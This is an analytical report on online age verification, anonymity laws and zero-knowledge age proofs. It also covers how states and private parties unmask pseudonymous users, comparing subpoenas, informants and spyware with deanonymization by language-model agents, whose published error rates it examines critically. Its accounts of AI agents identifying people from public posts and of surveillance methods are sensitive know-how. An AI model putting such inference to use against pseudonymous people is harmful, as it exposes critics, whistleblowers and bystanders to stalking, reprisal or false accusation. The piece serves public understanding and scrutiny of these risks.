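| Device signal | A birth date, entered when setting up the device | The maker of the operating system knows the age, and apps get an age bracket | The maker, if it logs requests, but not apps using the bracket alone |
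| Identity wallet | A signed credential stored on a phone | The issuer knows the name, and the site may get only "over 18" | Sites, if the phone shows the same signature each time |

In theory, a face scan reveals the least about a user because it needs no name. But its estimate can be off by a few years, so a platform that wants to exclude every child under the legal age has to set the pass mark higher. If estimates can be wrong by up to four years and the limit is 16, the pass mark has to be at least 20. Everyone over 24 would then pass, but people between 16 and 24 might fail and have to prove their age another way, often with a document.

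Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that in October Ofcom named four methods that can reliably establish whether someone is 16, preferably with a second method as back-up: document matching, bank records, digital identity services and face scans. All four depend on photo identification at some stage. Ofcom dropped credit card, mobile network and email checks because they can only show that someone is 18.

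### The law in December 2026

The British government laid rules before Parliament on 8 December 2026 that would stop under-16s holding accounts on large social media services. The culture department expects the rules to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Threads, Twitch, Pinterest, Reddit and Discord (DCMS, *Childhood first*, 2026). Pseudonyms are the norm on Reddit and the chat service Discord. The rules would start on 26 May 2027 if both Houses approve them (EconoTimes, *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that, according to Ofcom, "many" adults will have to verify their age.

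The government also plans rules by May 2027 to stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without an account. Someone who reads a site without logging in might then have to accept a plainer version or sign up and prove their age.

Australia acted first, with its Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024. The Act requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but does not let them make a government document the only way to prove age. *Online safety for under 16s* (obiterj, 2026), a post on a British law blog, notes that the Act took effect on 10 December 2025 and that parents cannot consent on a child's behalf.

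In the United States, most age-check laws come from the states. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices treated the burden on adults as incidental to protecting children, and three wanted a stricter test. More than 20 states had similar laws by then.

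The ruling does not settle whether states can require age checks for ordinary social media. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce such a law while it was being challenged, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The social network Bluesky responded by blocking users in Mississippi instead of checking everybody's age.

The House and Senate have not agreed on a national rule. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, but key senators gave it little chance in that form. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote a rival bill, called it a "pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in their *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), because the House had removed a duty of care towards children. They objected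 to the bill's weakness, not to age checks. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that a Senate committee unanimously approved their bill on 5 August.

Opponents and reporters also disagree about how the House bill would affect state law. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, says in *KIDS Act (H.R. 7757)* that the bill would require age checks on sites where, to the operator's knowledge, more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, and would override every state age-verification law. The payments news site PYMNTS says the bill would let states adopt stronger safeguards. The two accounts may each be right about different parts of the package.

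California's Digital Age Assurance Act collects ages through the device instead of the website. As signed in October 2025, it requires makers of operating systems, from 1 January 2027, to ask for the user's birth date or age during set-up and to tell apps which of four age brackets the user is in. Nobody has to check the answer, so the requirement is easy to evade. But adults do not have to show a document, and apps learn only that they are 18 or over.

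The European Union has no general age-check rule for social media. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors, but not to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The European Commission has found that some platforms failed to deal properly with the risk of under-13s using their services, and it has developed an age-verification app, according to Mondaq's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children*.

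A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Citizens may choose whether to use it, and the regulation protects the use of freely chosen pseudonyms except where another law requires identification.

China has gone furthest on identity checks. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law required real-name registration for services such as posting online. Since July 2025, citizens have been able to apply for a state-issued internet number and certificate, which let them register with a platform without giving it their name or identity number. Officials describe the scheme as voluntary and as a protection against leaks by companies. It reduces the personal data a platform holds, but the state could in principle use the central service to see which platforms a person signs up to, without having to ask each company.

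Visitors can get around national checks by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports that British VPN use surged after checks began in July 2025. But in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's response to a consultation, the science and technology department (DSIT) promises that it "will not ban or age-gate VPNs." It cites a survey in which 32% of children admitted getting past a check, most often with a false birth date (13%) or someone else's account (9%). It expects platforms to detect evasion and may reconsider its position on VPNs. According to the Free Speech Coalition, the House's KIDS Act would require "reasonable measures to address circumvention" but does not mention VPNs. China permits only state-approved VPN services.

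### Why supporters want identification

Supporters of age checks argue that children come across pornography, grooming and self-harm material because websites accept any birth date a visitor types in. Ofcom found that Britain's ten most popular pornography sites now all check ages, and that the checks often seem to deter children who reach them. However, almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks, so the benefit depends on enforcement against smaller sites.

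The argument for identifying adults is that it makes them accountable. If nobody knows who runs an account, a fraudster or abuser who loses it can return under another name. Software can now run many such accounts at once.

In *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*, Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025) propose that identity requirements should grow with an account's reach, measured by followers, views and shares. Small accounts could remain fully pseudonymous. Above a threshold, the platform would check the owner's government identity, keep it private, and delay posts for a short cooling-off period. The largest accounts would also need independent fact-checking before the platform amplified their posts on politics, health or money. A single viral post would move its author up a tier.

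The researchers point out that Reddit's volunteer moderators already impose more conditions on participation as communities grow. One large forum privately verifies its guests' identities but lets them use a pseudonym in public. Most of the conditions the researchers describe, such as a minimum account age or approval score, do not involve identity, so the evidence supports making participation harder more strongly than it supports collecting identity documents.

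Basing identity checks on an account's reach also causes problems. A whistleblower whose post spread widely would have to identify themselves just when they had most to fear, and the platform would then hold a record that a court could demand. Someone running a thousand automated accounts with a hundred followers each could keep them all in the lowest tier.

The American Mind's *Radical Transparency Is the Future of Internet Discourse* predicts that readers, not legislators, will push users towards identifying themselves. It argues that once people can no longer tell machine-made accounts from human ones, they will ignore speakers nobody vouches for. Its author would pay for a feed of mostly verified accounts, and expects the value of a truly anonymous account to "approach zero".

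The essay allows for pseudonyms. Trusted friends could vouch for an account's owner, or an outside company could check the owner's identity and tell the platform only that the person is real. But a verified person can still post machine-written text, so verification alone would not give readers the authenticity the author wants. If the essay's prediction is right, unverified pseudonyms would remain legal but lose most of their audience.

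### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried compulsory identification in 2007. Its largest websites had to verify users' identities, usually by checking their national resident registration numbers, before letting them post. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with 100,000 daily visitors. Users could still display a pseudonym, so the system resembled the middle tier of the reach-based proposal but covered everyone.

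The effect on abuse was modest. The communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. That comparison has no control group, and fierce political protests in 2008 may have hidden a larger effect. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University found that swearing and similar behaviour fell by as much as 30% overall. People who posted once or twice changed most, while heavy posters hardly changed.

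The drawbacks were easier to see. In 2009 Google disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying users. In 2011, when South Korea had about 50 million people, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from a company that ran a popular portal and social network.

In August 2012 South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the country's internet real-name rule. The court found no sign that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. It held that the public benefit did not justify the restriction on speech. The case is good evidence that such a national rule can be reversed, but weaker evidence about modern age checks, which need not give the platform a user's name.

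### Leaks, silence and missing papers

Stored identity documents can leak. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer-service contractor and might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had submitted the documents in age-related appeals, some only because Discord had doubted their age. A few months earlier Tea, an app where women discussed men anonymously, had exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification.

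Smalley (2026) reports in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* that Britain's privacy regulator reviewed 14 age-check providers and concluded that the checks need not threaten privacy. That may be true of a well-run provider, but Discord users' identity documents leaked through customer support, which a review of age-check companies could easily miss.

Checks can also discourage lawful reading and speech. Ofcom reports that many pornography sites lost much of their traffic after introducing checks, while some sites without them became more popular. Nobody knows how many of the lost visitors were children, how many were adults unwilling to show a face or document, and how many had switched on a VPN. The worry is greater for people who want to ask about abortion, debt or leaving a religion, because they may decide not to ask, and the statistics would not show it.

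Some people cannot pass a check. Stanciuc reports Ofcom's estimate that about 94% of British 16- and 17-year-olds have photo identification, and says that the rest would need to get some. There are roughly 1.6 million people of that age, so the remaining 6% is nearly 100,000 people. Adults without papers, such as some migrants and homeless people, face the same obstacle. Transgender people whose documents show a former name or an old photograph may face it too.

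### Proving an age without showing a document

Zero-knowledge proofs may address some of these objections. They let someone prove a statement such as "I am over 18" to a website without revealing anything else.

The example keeps only remainders after dividing by 23. Ana's secret is 7. Her public number is 13, the remainder of 2⁷, or 128. To prove she knows the secret, she picks a random number, 4, and sends the website 2⁴, or 16. The website replies with a random challenge, 3. Ana calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she subtracts 22 and sends 3.

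The website then compares 2³, which is 8, with 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8. The match shows that Ana knows the secret, although she never sent it. Someone without the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, so a bluff would work one time in 11. In a real system the numbers have dozens of digits, so a bluff would almost never work, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public number to the secret.

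An age proof applies the same idea to a longer statement.

1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks Ana's identity once. It signs a digital credential containing her birth date and a public key, and the matching secret key stays in a protected chip in her phone.
2. A website asks for proof that she is over 18 and sends a fresh random challenge.
3. Ana unlocks the phone, and the chip signs the challenge with the secret key.
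4. The phone computes a proof that an accepted issuer signed the credential, that the birth date in it is early enough, and that the key in it signed this challenge. The proof reveals neither the birth date, nor the key, nor the issuer's signature.
5. The website checks the proof against the issuer's public key and records only that the visitor passed.

If Ana returns tomorrow, the phone computes a new proof that looks unrelated to the first. An ordinary signed credential would have the same signature on every visit, even if it contained only "over 18", so two websites could compare signatures and find that they had the same visitor. A group of cryptographers raised this objection to the design of the EU's wallets in 2024. The blueprint for the EU's age app relied at first on single-use credentials, which prevent websites from comparing visits. But an issuer that kept a list of them could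 still identify a visitor with a website's help.

### Does it answer the objection?

Zero-knowledge proofs deal well with the Discord problem, because the website never holds a document that could leak. They also stop the issuer from learning which websites Ana visits, as long as her phone does not contact the issuer each time to confirm that the credential is still valid. But she must still trust the issuer, which knows her name, decides who qualifies and may be able to cancel her credential. A proof usually also reveals which issuer signed it, which narrows the candidate pool sharply if the issuer serves a small country and the website has few visitors from there.

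Tying the credential to a phone stops one adult from copying it for thousands of teenagers, but an adult could still run a service that passes strangers' challenges to their own phone. At one request every ten seconds, the phone could pass age checks for 8,640 people a day, and nobody would notice because nobody can link the proofs.

Designers can limit this by giving each phone a small supply of proofs, or by making it produce the same code every time it visits a given website. The repeated code would also let a platform enforce one account per person. But if Ana kept two pseudonyms on that website, the platform would know that they belonged to one person, though it would not know her name. Requiring the protected chip also excludes people with old phones, and possibly those who run their own software.

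The proof also doesn't hide anything outside the age check. The website still sees Ana's network address and browser fingerprint, and anyone can read what she posts. A law requiring platforms to hold users' legal names, as the reach-based proposal would for mid-sized accounts, would defeat the proof's purpose of keeping her identity private.

Much then depends on whether platforms must accept such proofs. In the EU, very large platforms that require users to authenticate themselves must accept the identity wallet if the user asks, and may request only the minimum data the service needs. The regulation's preamble recommends but does not require that member states build zero-knowledge proofs into the wallets. Britain lets platforms choose among effective methods, and Australia requires an alternative to government documents but does not require that alternative to hide the user's identity.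 A British platform could therefore offer only a face scan with a passport as back-up, and a user with a zero-knowledge credential on their phone would have no right to use it instead.

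## The reply that powerful actors never needed inference

A government that wants to know who runs an account can order the platform to hand over the email address, phone number and IP addresses behind it, without having to infer the owner's identity from their writing. Governments, large companies and rich litigants had such direct methods long before language models existed. Critics of the forecast conclude that cheap inference changes little for anyone a powerful actor seriously wants to find.

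Direct methods also tend to be more reliable. Lermen and colleagues' agent misidentified one in ten of the Hacker News users it named, while a phone company is rarely wrong about who pays a bill. A commenter on Schneier's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), a blog post about that study, asks whether anything has changed for "high-value targets", who already had to watch what they revealed. On this view, a pseudonym could hide someone from neighbours and employers but never from a state with power over the platform, so dissidents are not losing any protection they had.

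### What each method needs and yields

American investigators usually start with a subpoena, a written demand that a prosecutor or agency can often issue without asking a judge. They can use it to get the name, email address and payment details that the user supplied, along with login times and IP addresses. They need a court order for other records, such as message headers, according to Meta's *Government Requests for User Data*. They need a search warrant to read the messages themselves, which a judge should grant only on probable cause.

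If a pseudonymous user never gave the platform a name, investigators take the IP address to the internet provider, which has a billing address. This step fails if the provider has deleted its logs, or if the IP address belongs to a VPN company that keeps none.

Governments elsewhere often have to ask the United States for help under a treaty, and an American court then issues the order or warrant. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait at about ten months, long enough for some providers to delete the logs. Newer agreements let a few countries, including Britain, send orders to American companies directly.

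Private parties can also use the courts to identify posters. Someone who claims that an unknown poster has defamed them can sue a "John Doe", the name American courts use for an unidentified defendant, and ask the judge for subpoenas to the platform and the internet provider. Filing in a federal court costs $405, though the lawyer costs far more. Many courts require more than an accusation. The test that a New Jersey appeals court set out in *Dendrite v. Doe* in 2001 requires the plaintiff to try to notify the poster, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Plaintiffs do win these orders. In 2022 a federal judge in California ordered the job review site Glassdoor to identify people who had posted harsh reviews of the toy maker Zuru, which wanted to sue them in New Zealand.

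An informant is useful when the target talks to other people. In 2011 the FBI arrested a member of the hacking group LulzSec, who agreed to help catch other hackers. One of them, whom he knew only by online names, had mentioned past arrests, time in prison and a habit of taking food from rubbish bins. FBI agents matched these remarks to Jeremy Hammond, then watched his home and found he was there when the hacker was online. Hammond later received a ten-year sentence. Governments can also recruit a platform's employees. American prosecutors said that in 2015 a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts.

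Spyware on a phone gives its buyer the owner's messages, photographs and locations, which almost always reveal the owner's identity, whatever network tools the owner uses. The buyer needs an unpatched security flaw and a way to reach the right device, such as a link sent to the pseudonymous account. In 2016 The New York Times reported that the Israeli company NSO Group charged governments $650,000 to infect ten phones, plus a $500,000 installation fee, which comes to $115,000 per phone for a customer that infected only ten.

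People without legal powers can hire an investigator, who may interview acquaintances or follow a suspect as well as search online. Others pose as the police to request user data. Reddit caught 11 such requests in the second half of 2025, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post by Reddit employee ailewu. Nobody knows how many fake requests platforms fail to catch.

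### How often companies hand over data

Governments made 374,516 requests to Meta for user data in the first half of 2025, up from 322,062 in the previous six months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. India made the most, and the United States came second with 81,064. Meta supplied data in response to 78.7% of requests, according to a chart on the data site Voronoi. Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, received only 1,179 requests in the same period, about two-thirds of them from the United States, according to The Intercept (2026).

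Chatbot companies now receive such requests too. OpenAI had 224 requests for account records, rather than the content of conversations, in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 620 for the first half of 2026, nearly three times as many. Anthropic had 20 in the second half of 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also had 20 in that period, but it collects little data about its users and deletes that data quickly.

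| Company | Period | Requests | Requests that yielded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, all types | First half of 2025 | 374,516 | 78.7% |
| OpenAI, content | Second half of 2025 | 75 | 62 (83%) |
| OpenAI, account records | Second half of 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) |
| Anthropic, account records | Second half of 2025 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Second half of 2025 | 20 | 2 (10%) |

A government that sends Meta a request therefore usually gets some data, which supports the critics. But the figures include investigations of people who use their own names, so they don't show how many requests unmasked anybody. The requests are also few relative to the more than three billion people who use Meta's apps, at fewer than one for every 8,000 users in half a year. Wikimedia's row shows that a state can obtain only the data a company has kept.

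### Two unmaskings without AI

Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, a drug market that customers could reach only through Tor, under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. In 2013 Gary Alford, a tax investigator assigned to the case, reasoned that the founder must have advertised the market when it opened. He searched Google for the earliest mentions and found posts from January 2011 recommending Silk Road as if the writer had just come across it. Months after those posts, someone using the same username looked for a programmer on a Bitcoin forum and gave an email address that contained Ulbricht's full name.

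Other investigators largely ignored the name until it matched two other records. Somebody had logged in to the market's server from a café near Ulbricht's home in San Francisco, and customs officers had intercepted a parcel of forged identity cards addressed to him. FBI agents arrested him in a public library that October, while an undercover agent who had joined the market's staff chatted with him online to make sure he was logged in.

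Alford needed only a search engine and patience, so the case is good evidence that determined investigators could manage without AI. It doesn't show that inference was unnecessary, because several agencies with full legal powers had worked on Silk Road since 2011 without settling on the right person, and the best lead came from old public posts.

The other case, which involved no police, concerned Economics Job Market Rumors, a forum where economists exchange gossip and, quite often, abuse. Its users had no lasting names. In each thread, the site gave each poster a four-character code calculated from the thread's number and the poster's IP address. Florian Ederer, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Kyle Jensen showed in *Anonymity and Identity Online* (2023) that anyone could work back from the codes to the addresses.

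Each character had 16 possible values, which makes 65,536 codes for about 4.3 billion addresses. A single code therefore fitted some 65,000 addresses and revealed very little. But when someone posted in several threads within a short time, their real address fitted one of the codes in every thread, while a wrong address fitted only occasionally, by chance. The researchers looked for addresses that fitted far more often than chance allowed. They recovered 47,630 addresses and linked them to 66.1% of roughly seven million posts from 12 years. An address does not by itself identify a person, and the researchers published only aggregate results, such as the finding that some posts came from elite universities. Someone with access to a university's network logs could have traced some of those posts to individuals.

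The economists didn't need a court order or the forum's help, and they covered most of the site at once. But their method depended on a flaw in that forum's software, and it stops working on new posts once the operator changes how the site generates the codes.

### Homeland Security's demands for names

Since 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security has tried to identify people who criticise its immigration agency, ICE, or report where its agents are. The case suits the critics' argument well, because the state is powerful and has jurisdiction over the platforms. It shows what such a state can get when companies and users resist.

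The department began with administrative subpoenas, which its own officials sign. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) report that it used to issue them sparingly to technology companies, mainly to find people behind serious crimes such as child trafficking. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) cites estimates that the department issues thousands, possibly tens of thousands, a year to organisations of all kinds. The project also relays a report that Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the demands about critics. *Lawsuit* (2026), an article on the news site Military.com, reports the department's defence that people threaten its officers and publish their personal details.

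A company can refuse an administrative subpoena, and the agency then has to ask a court to enforce it. In 10 of the 15 cases that EFF listed in August 2026, the government withdrew its demand, usually after a user went to court or a company objected. In two of those 10, a grand jury subpoena replaced the withdrawn demand. Companies handed over data in three cases, and T-Mobile did so on the day of the demand. The remaining two were still in dispute. Some of the people on the list had used their own names, so the government wanted other information about them.

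The list is a poor guide to how often resistance works, because a demand usually becomes public when a company tells the user, who then fights it. Demands that companies quietly obey may never become public.

Companies have resisted only up to a point. EFF reports that Meta told ICE in September 2025 that it had no legal authority to demand records about accounts that tracked immigration raids in Pennsylvania, but then told the users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. The users went to court with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the government withdrew its demand. Reddit objected to three subpoenas covering 11 users, and the department withdrew those too. In 2017 Twitter went further and sued over a similar demand, which the department dropped a day later.

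One Reddit user's case shows how a government can try again after withdrawing a demand for a user's information. The Department of Homeland Security (2026) used a customs law to demand all of Reddit's subscriber information on somebody who had criticised ICE. Reddit told the user, whose lawyers challenged the demand in California, and the government withdrew it in March 2026. According to the user's lawyers, in Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026), a grand jury in Washington demanded the same information and more the next day. The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user* reports a gap of four days and says the new subpoena told Reddit to keep it secret.

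Grand juries decide whether prosecutors may bring charges, but prosecutors issue most grand jury subpoenas, and judges rarely block them. In June a judge refused to quash the subpoena about the Reddit user. He then paused the disclosure during the user's appeal (Civil Liberties Defense Center, *What Happens When the Government Doesn’t Like Your Posts?*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in late October, when civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting the user (Trujillo, *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users*, 2026).

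The legal fight widened on 16 November, when four users of Bluesky, X and Meta's services filed a class action against what the government calls "Investigation 18". ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) says that their filings identify 35 grand jury subpoenas and suggest many more. The government has until 14 December to answer, and a judge will hear arguments on 6 January, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

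These cases count against the claim that a strong state can unmask almost anyone it chooses. Homeland Security failed to get several names, at least by this route and for now, even though it demanded them twice or defended its demands in court. The cases also show that the protection depends on a user finding out about the demand and getting a lawyer.

### The limits that inference avoids

A user can fight a demand for their data only after learning of it, and courts often prevent that. In the first half of 2025, 77.3% of the American requests Meta received came with orders forbidding it to tell the user. Companies can challenge such orders, and Reason (2025) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against a year-long order that had stopped X from telling customers about Justice Department demands for their records. But in another case in February 2026, the same court, the D.C. Circuit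 (2026), left most of the government's applications for secrecy orders under seal.

Even a secret legal demand leaves a dated, signed document that someone at the company has to read. Users can sue over it, journalists can publish it, and an inspector general can investigate it, as one did after the Twitter case. When an official runs a critic's public posts through a language model instead, there is no demand for a company to challenge, and the critic does not get ten days to find a lawyer. The official does not need a judge's approval and needs little money, since Lermen and colleagues paid only $1 to $4 per attempt.

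Inference can also let a government identify a critic without the cooperation of a foreign platform. A government may want the name of someone who lives in its capital and posts on an American forum. If the forum refuses, the government must wait for a treaty request to succeed, and the United States may reject one that concerns political speech. But if the critic's posts reveal an occupation, a district and a recent surgery, officials may be able to work out the name. They can then use their ordinary powers at home, including seizing the critic's phone. Inference is probably most valuable to a state that has full power over the person but none over the platform.

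Direct methods can reach thousands of people at once, as the Saudi and economics forum cases show. In 2015 the FBI took over a child abuse site on Tor and ran it for about two weeks. Under a single warrant, it used hacking software that made visitors' computers report their real IP addresses, reaching more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. But each of these operations needed something unusual, such as an insider, a software flaw or control of the server, whereas inference from public posts can be repeated on any forum with enough text.

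Inference is limited by what people have written. Someone who posts only short comments about chess gives a language model little evidence of who they are, but the platform still logs their IP addresses. A subpoena would therefore identify some people whom inference would miss, while inference could identify people whose platform deletes its logs or ignores foreign police. A state that can use both methods can identify more people than a state limited to one.

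### From a guess to a warrant

Investigators can also use the two approaches in sequence. In an earlier case described by the ACLU of DC, an automated search by the US Capitol Police apparently flagged an anonymous blogger's crude remarks about politicians. The search found only the text, so the government sought the writer's name from the blog's host with a grand jury subpoena, which it withdrew after the blogger challenged it. A language model could also supply a probable name, as people did by hand in the Silk Road and LulzSec cases, and investigators would then need direct methods only to confirm it.

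Another commenter on Schneier's post argues that a model's match could never prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but might one day persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. Whether a match should justify a warrant depends on how often the account's owner is among the candidates. A method that gets 80% of its names right when half of the account owners are in the candidate pool may get only 17% right when 5% are, and police who acted on every name would mostly search the homes of uninvolved people. A judge who hears only that the tool was 90% precise in a published test cannot tell which situation applies.

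The person searched may never learn that a model was involved. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration told agents to conceal tips from sources such as intercepts and to reconstruct the investigation from evidence they could show in court. Agents could conceal a model's guess in the same way.

Weaker actors gain more from inference because they had fewer other ways to identify people, but they often cannot check the answer. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users trying to identify the attackers from photographs wrongly accused a missing student. Police could rule him out by other means. A crowd using a model that produces a name with high confidence would also struggle to check it, and could accuse the wrong person much sooner.

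| Actor | Direct methods available | What inference adds |
|---|---|---|
| State at home | Subpoenas, warrants, informants, spyware, purchased records | Names without telling a company, the user or a court, and leads when there is no suspect |
| State abroad | Treaty requests, recruited insiders, spyware | A way around a platform that refuses, above all when the user lives under that state's police |
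| Company | Civil suits, private investigators, its own customer records | A likely name without first having to show a judge a strong case |
| Employer | Logs from work devices and networks, investigators, civil suits | Cheap routine checks on all staff and applicants |
| Stalker | Mutual acquaintances, people-search sites, fake police requests | Skilled research for a few dollars, including on strangers known only by a username |
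| Online mob | Volunteers' time, tips, leaked databases | Speed and more names to accuse, with no dependable way to confirm them |

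## Do the experiments hold for people who are trying to stay hidden?

Researchers measured the models' error rates mostly on people who were not hiding, and anyone who acts on a model's guess is relying on those rates. A reader of Schneier's post suggested that someone who had worked hard to stay anonymous was probably safe from the new methods. The published tests included too few such people to show whether this is true.

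### How people came to be in the tests

Researchers usually know who owns an account because the owner disclosed it. All 338 Hacker News users studied by Lermen and colleagues, for example, had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers edited the profiles but kept the names of colleagues and local businesses, because searching for a café doesn't turn up its customers. Someone hiding from an employer would probably never have named a colleague.

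Splitting one account in two avoids this bias, because it doesn't require the user to have revealed anything. But both halves come from a person with the same interests and no wish to keep them apart. Someone who opens a second account to write about a divorce will often avoid the subjects and communities of the first. The system could still match a lasting hobby or home town despite the year-long gap in each Reddit history.

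The split tests also favoured people who had written a lot. Each Reddit history needed at least 200 comments, with at least 100 on each side of the gap, and the researchers placed the gap to make the smaller half as large as possible. In the film test they kept only users who had mentioned at least one film in both places, since no method could link the others by their taste in films. These choices make sense for measuring what a method can do, but recall would probably be lower for an account with thirty comments.

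The people in old search logs did not volunteer their identities, but nobody has a list of who they were. Ko and colleagues therefore reported the number of AOL users whose identities they could corroborate, which was ten, rather than a rate. That count does not measure error, because it leaves out wrong names that lack supporting evidence.

### Do wrong guesses carry over?

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for real pseudonymous accounts, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same. They see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker, whose confidence matches how often it is right, would guess wrongly more often about an average user than about a test subject. They conclude that when the system makes a guess, the guess is likely to be correct in any setting.

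The agent misnamed 7.4% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit academics and 2.8% of the Reddit users who had asked for comments on their CVs. The two Reddit groups are so small that chance could explain much of the difference between them.

Wen and Li's artificial interviews allow a better comparison. Across their 15 set-ups, 90% of the confident answers about professors were right, compared with 48% of those about actors. Recall was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. Together, these figures imply about six confident wrong names per hundred interviews for professors, and six or seven for actors.

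So the rate of wrong guesses was about the same for the hardest occupation as for the easiest. Precision still fell by almost half, because most of the correct answers had disappeared. Careful users probably resemble the actors in this respect. An attacker would seldom identify them, and a larger share of the names it produced would be wrong.

The argument also depends on the attacker being well calibrated. Wen and Li found that the same confidence label could correspond to very different accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "very high" confidence answers were right 97% of the time, but its "high" confidence answers only 44%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers were right 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it. An attacker can check a model's calibration only on people whose identities are already known, and those people were mostly not hiding.

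### When most accounts have no match

In the tests so far, every target had an owner whom the attacker could in principle find. Somebody who runs the same system on every account in a forum has no such assurance. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision in this situation:

Precision = *bR* / (*bR* + *bM* + (1 − *b*)*A*)

Here *b* is the base rate and *R* is recall. *M* is the false-match rate, the share of accounts with a true match for which the attacker picks the wrong person. *A* is the false-alarm rate, the share of accounts with no match for which the attacker names anyone.

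For the agent on Hacker News, *R* was 67% and *M* was 7.4%. Nobody has measured *A* for the agent. If it is also 7.4% and one account in ten has a match, *bR* is 0.067, *bM* is 0.0074 and (1 − *b*)*A* is 0.0666. Precision is then 0.067/0.141, or about 48%, down from 90%.

That assumption may make the agent look more accurate than it is. When an account has a match, finding the right person keeps the agent from naming a wrong one. The agent failed to find the right person for 112 of the 338 users, and it named somebody else for 25 of those 112, or 22%. An account without a match has no right person to find, so the agent's false-alarm rate on such accounts may be closer to 22%. The table applies both rates to 10,000 accounts.

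| Base rate | Correct names | Wrong names, if *A* is 7.4% | Precision, if *A* is 7.4% | Precision, if *A* is 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,700 | 740 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 3,350 | 740 | 82% | 69% |
| 10% | 670 | 740 | 48% | 24% |
| 1% | 67 | 740 | 8% | 3% |

An attacker can reduce false alarms by keeping only the names that recur over several runs, as Wen and Li did with the real Anthropic interviews. Their main method produced a confident name for 72 transcripts, but only 42 passed this check. Some of the 30 rejected names may have been right. The 42 that passed may also include errors, because an agent can find the same wrong person every time if that person fits the description.

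### One match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues also report that their system reaches at least 9% recall at 90% precision even when only one account in 10,000 has a match. If so, an attacker could search an entire platform for a handful of people, and most of the matches returned would be correct.

The paper does not give the false-alarm rate this requires, but it follows from the formula. Suppose the attacker searches 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 have a match. At 9% recall, the system finds 900 of them. For 90% precision, it can make at most 100 wrong matches. Almost all of the 100 million accounts have no match, so the false-alarm rate can be no higher than about one in a million.

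The researchers tested 5,000 accounts with no match. A single false alarm among them would have given a rate of one in 5,000, or 20,000 wrong names in the imagined search, and a precision of about 4%. The reported result is therefore possible only if the system raised no false alarms at the threshold used. In the paper's appendix, the rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of unmatched accounts, so no false alarms means a rate of zero. The base rate then cancels out of the formula, which would explain why recall levels off at about 9% instead of continuing to fall as matches become rarer.

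By the usual statistical standard, a test with no false alarms in 5,000 accounts cannot rule out a true rate of up to six in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be 0.9994⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At six in 10,000, the search would return about 60,000 wrong names along with the 900 right ones, a precision of 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million unmatched accounts without a false alarm. The 5,000 accounts support 90% precision at this recall only if at least about one account in 17 has a match.

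Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates vary a great deal at low base rates, and say that accurate ones would require rerunning the attack many times, at prohibitive cost. Reruns would average out the randomness in the models' answers but would not add any unmatched accounts. The researchers also left out the tournament step that gave their best results, because it makes each account's score depend on the other accounts. They therefore did not measure their strongest system's precision at any base rate below 100%.

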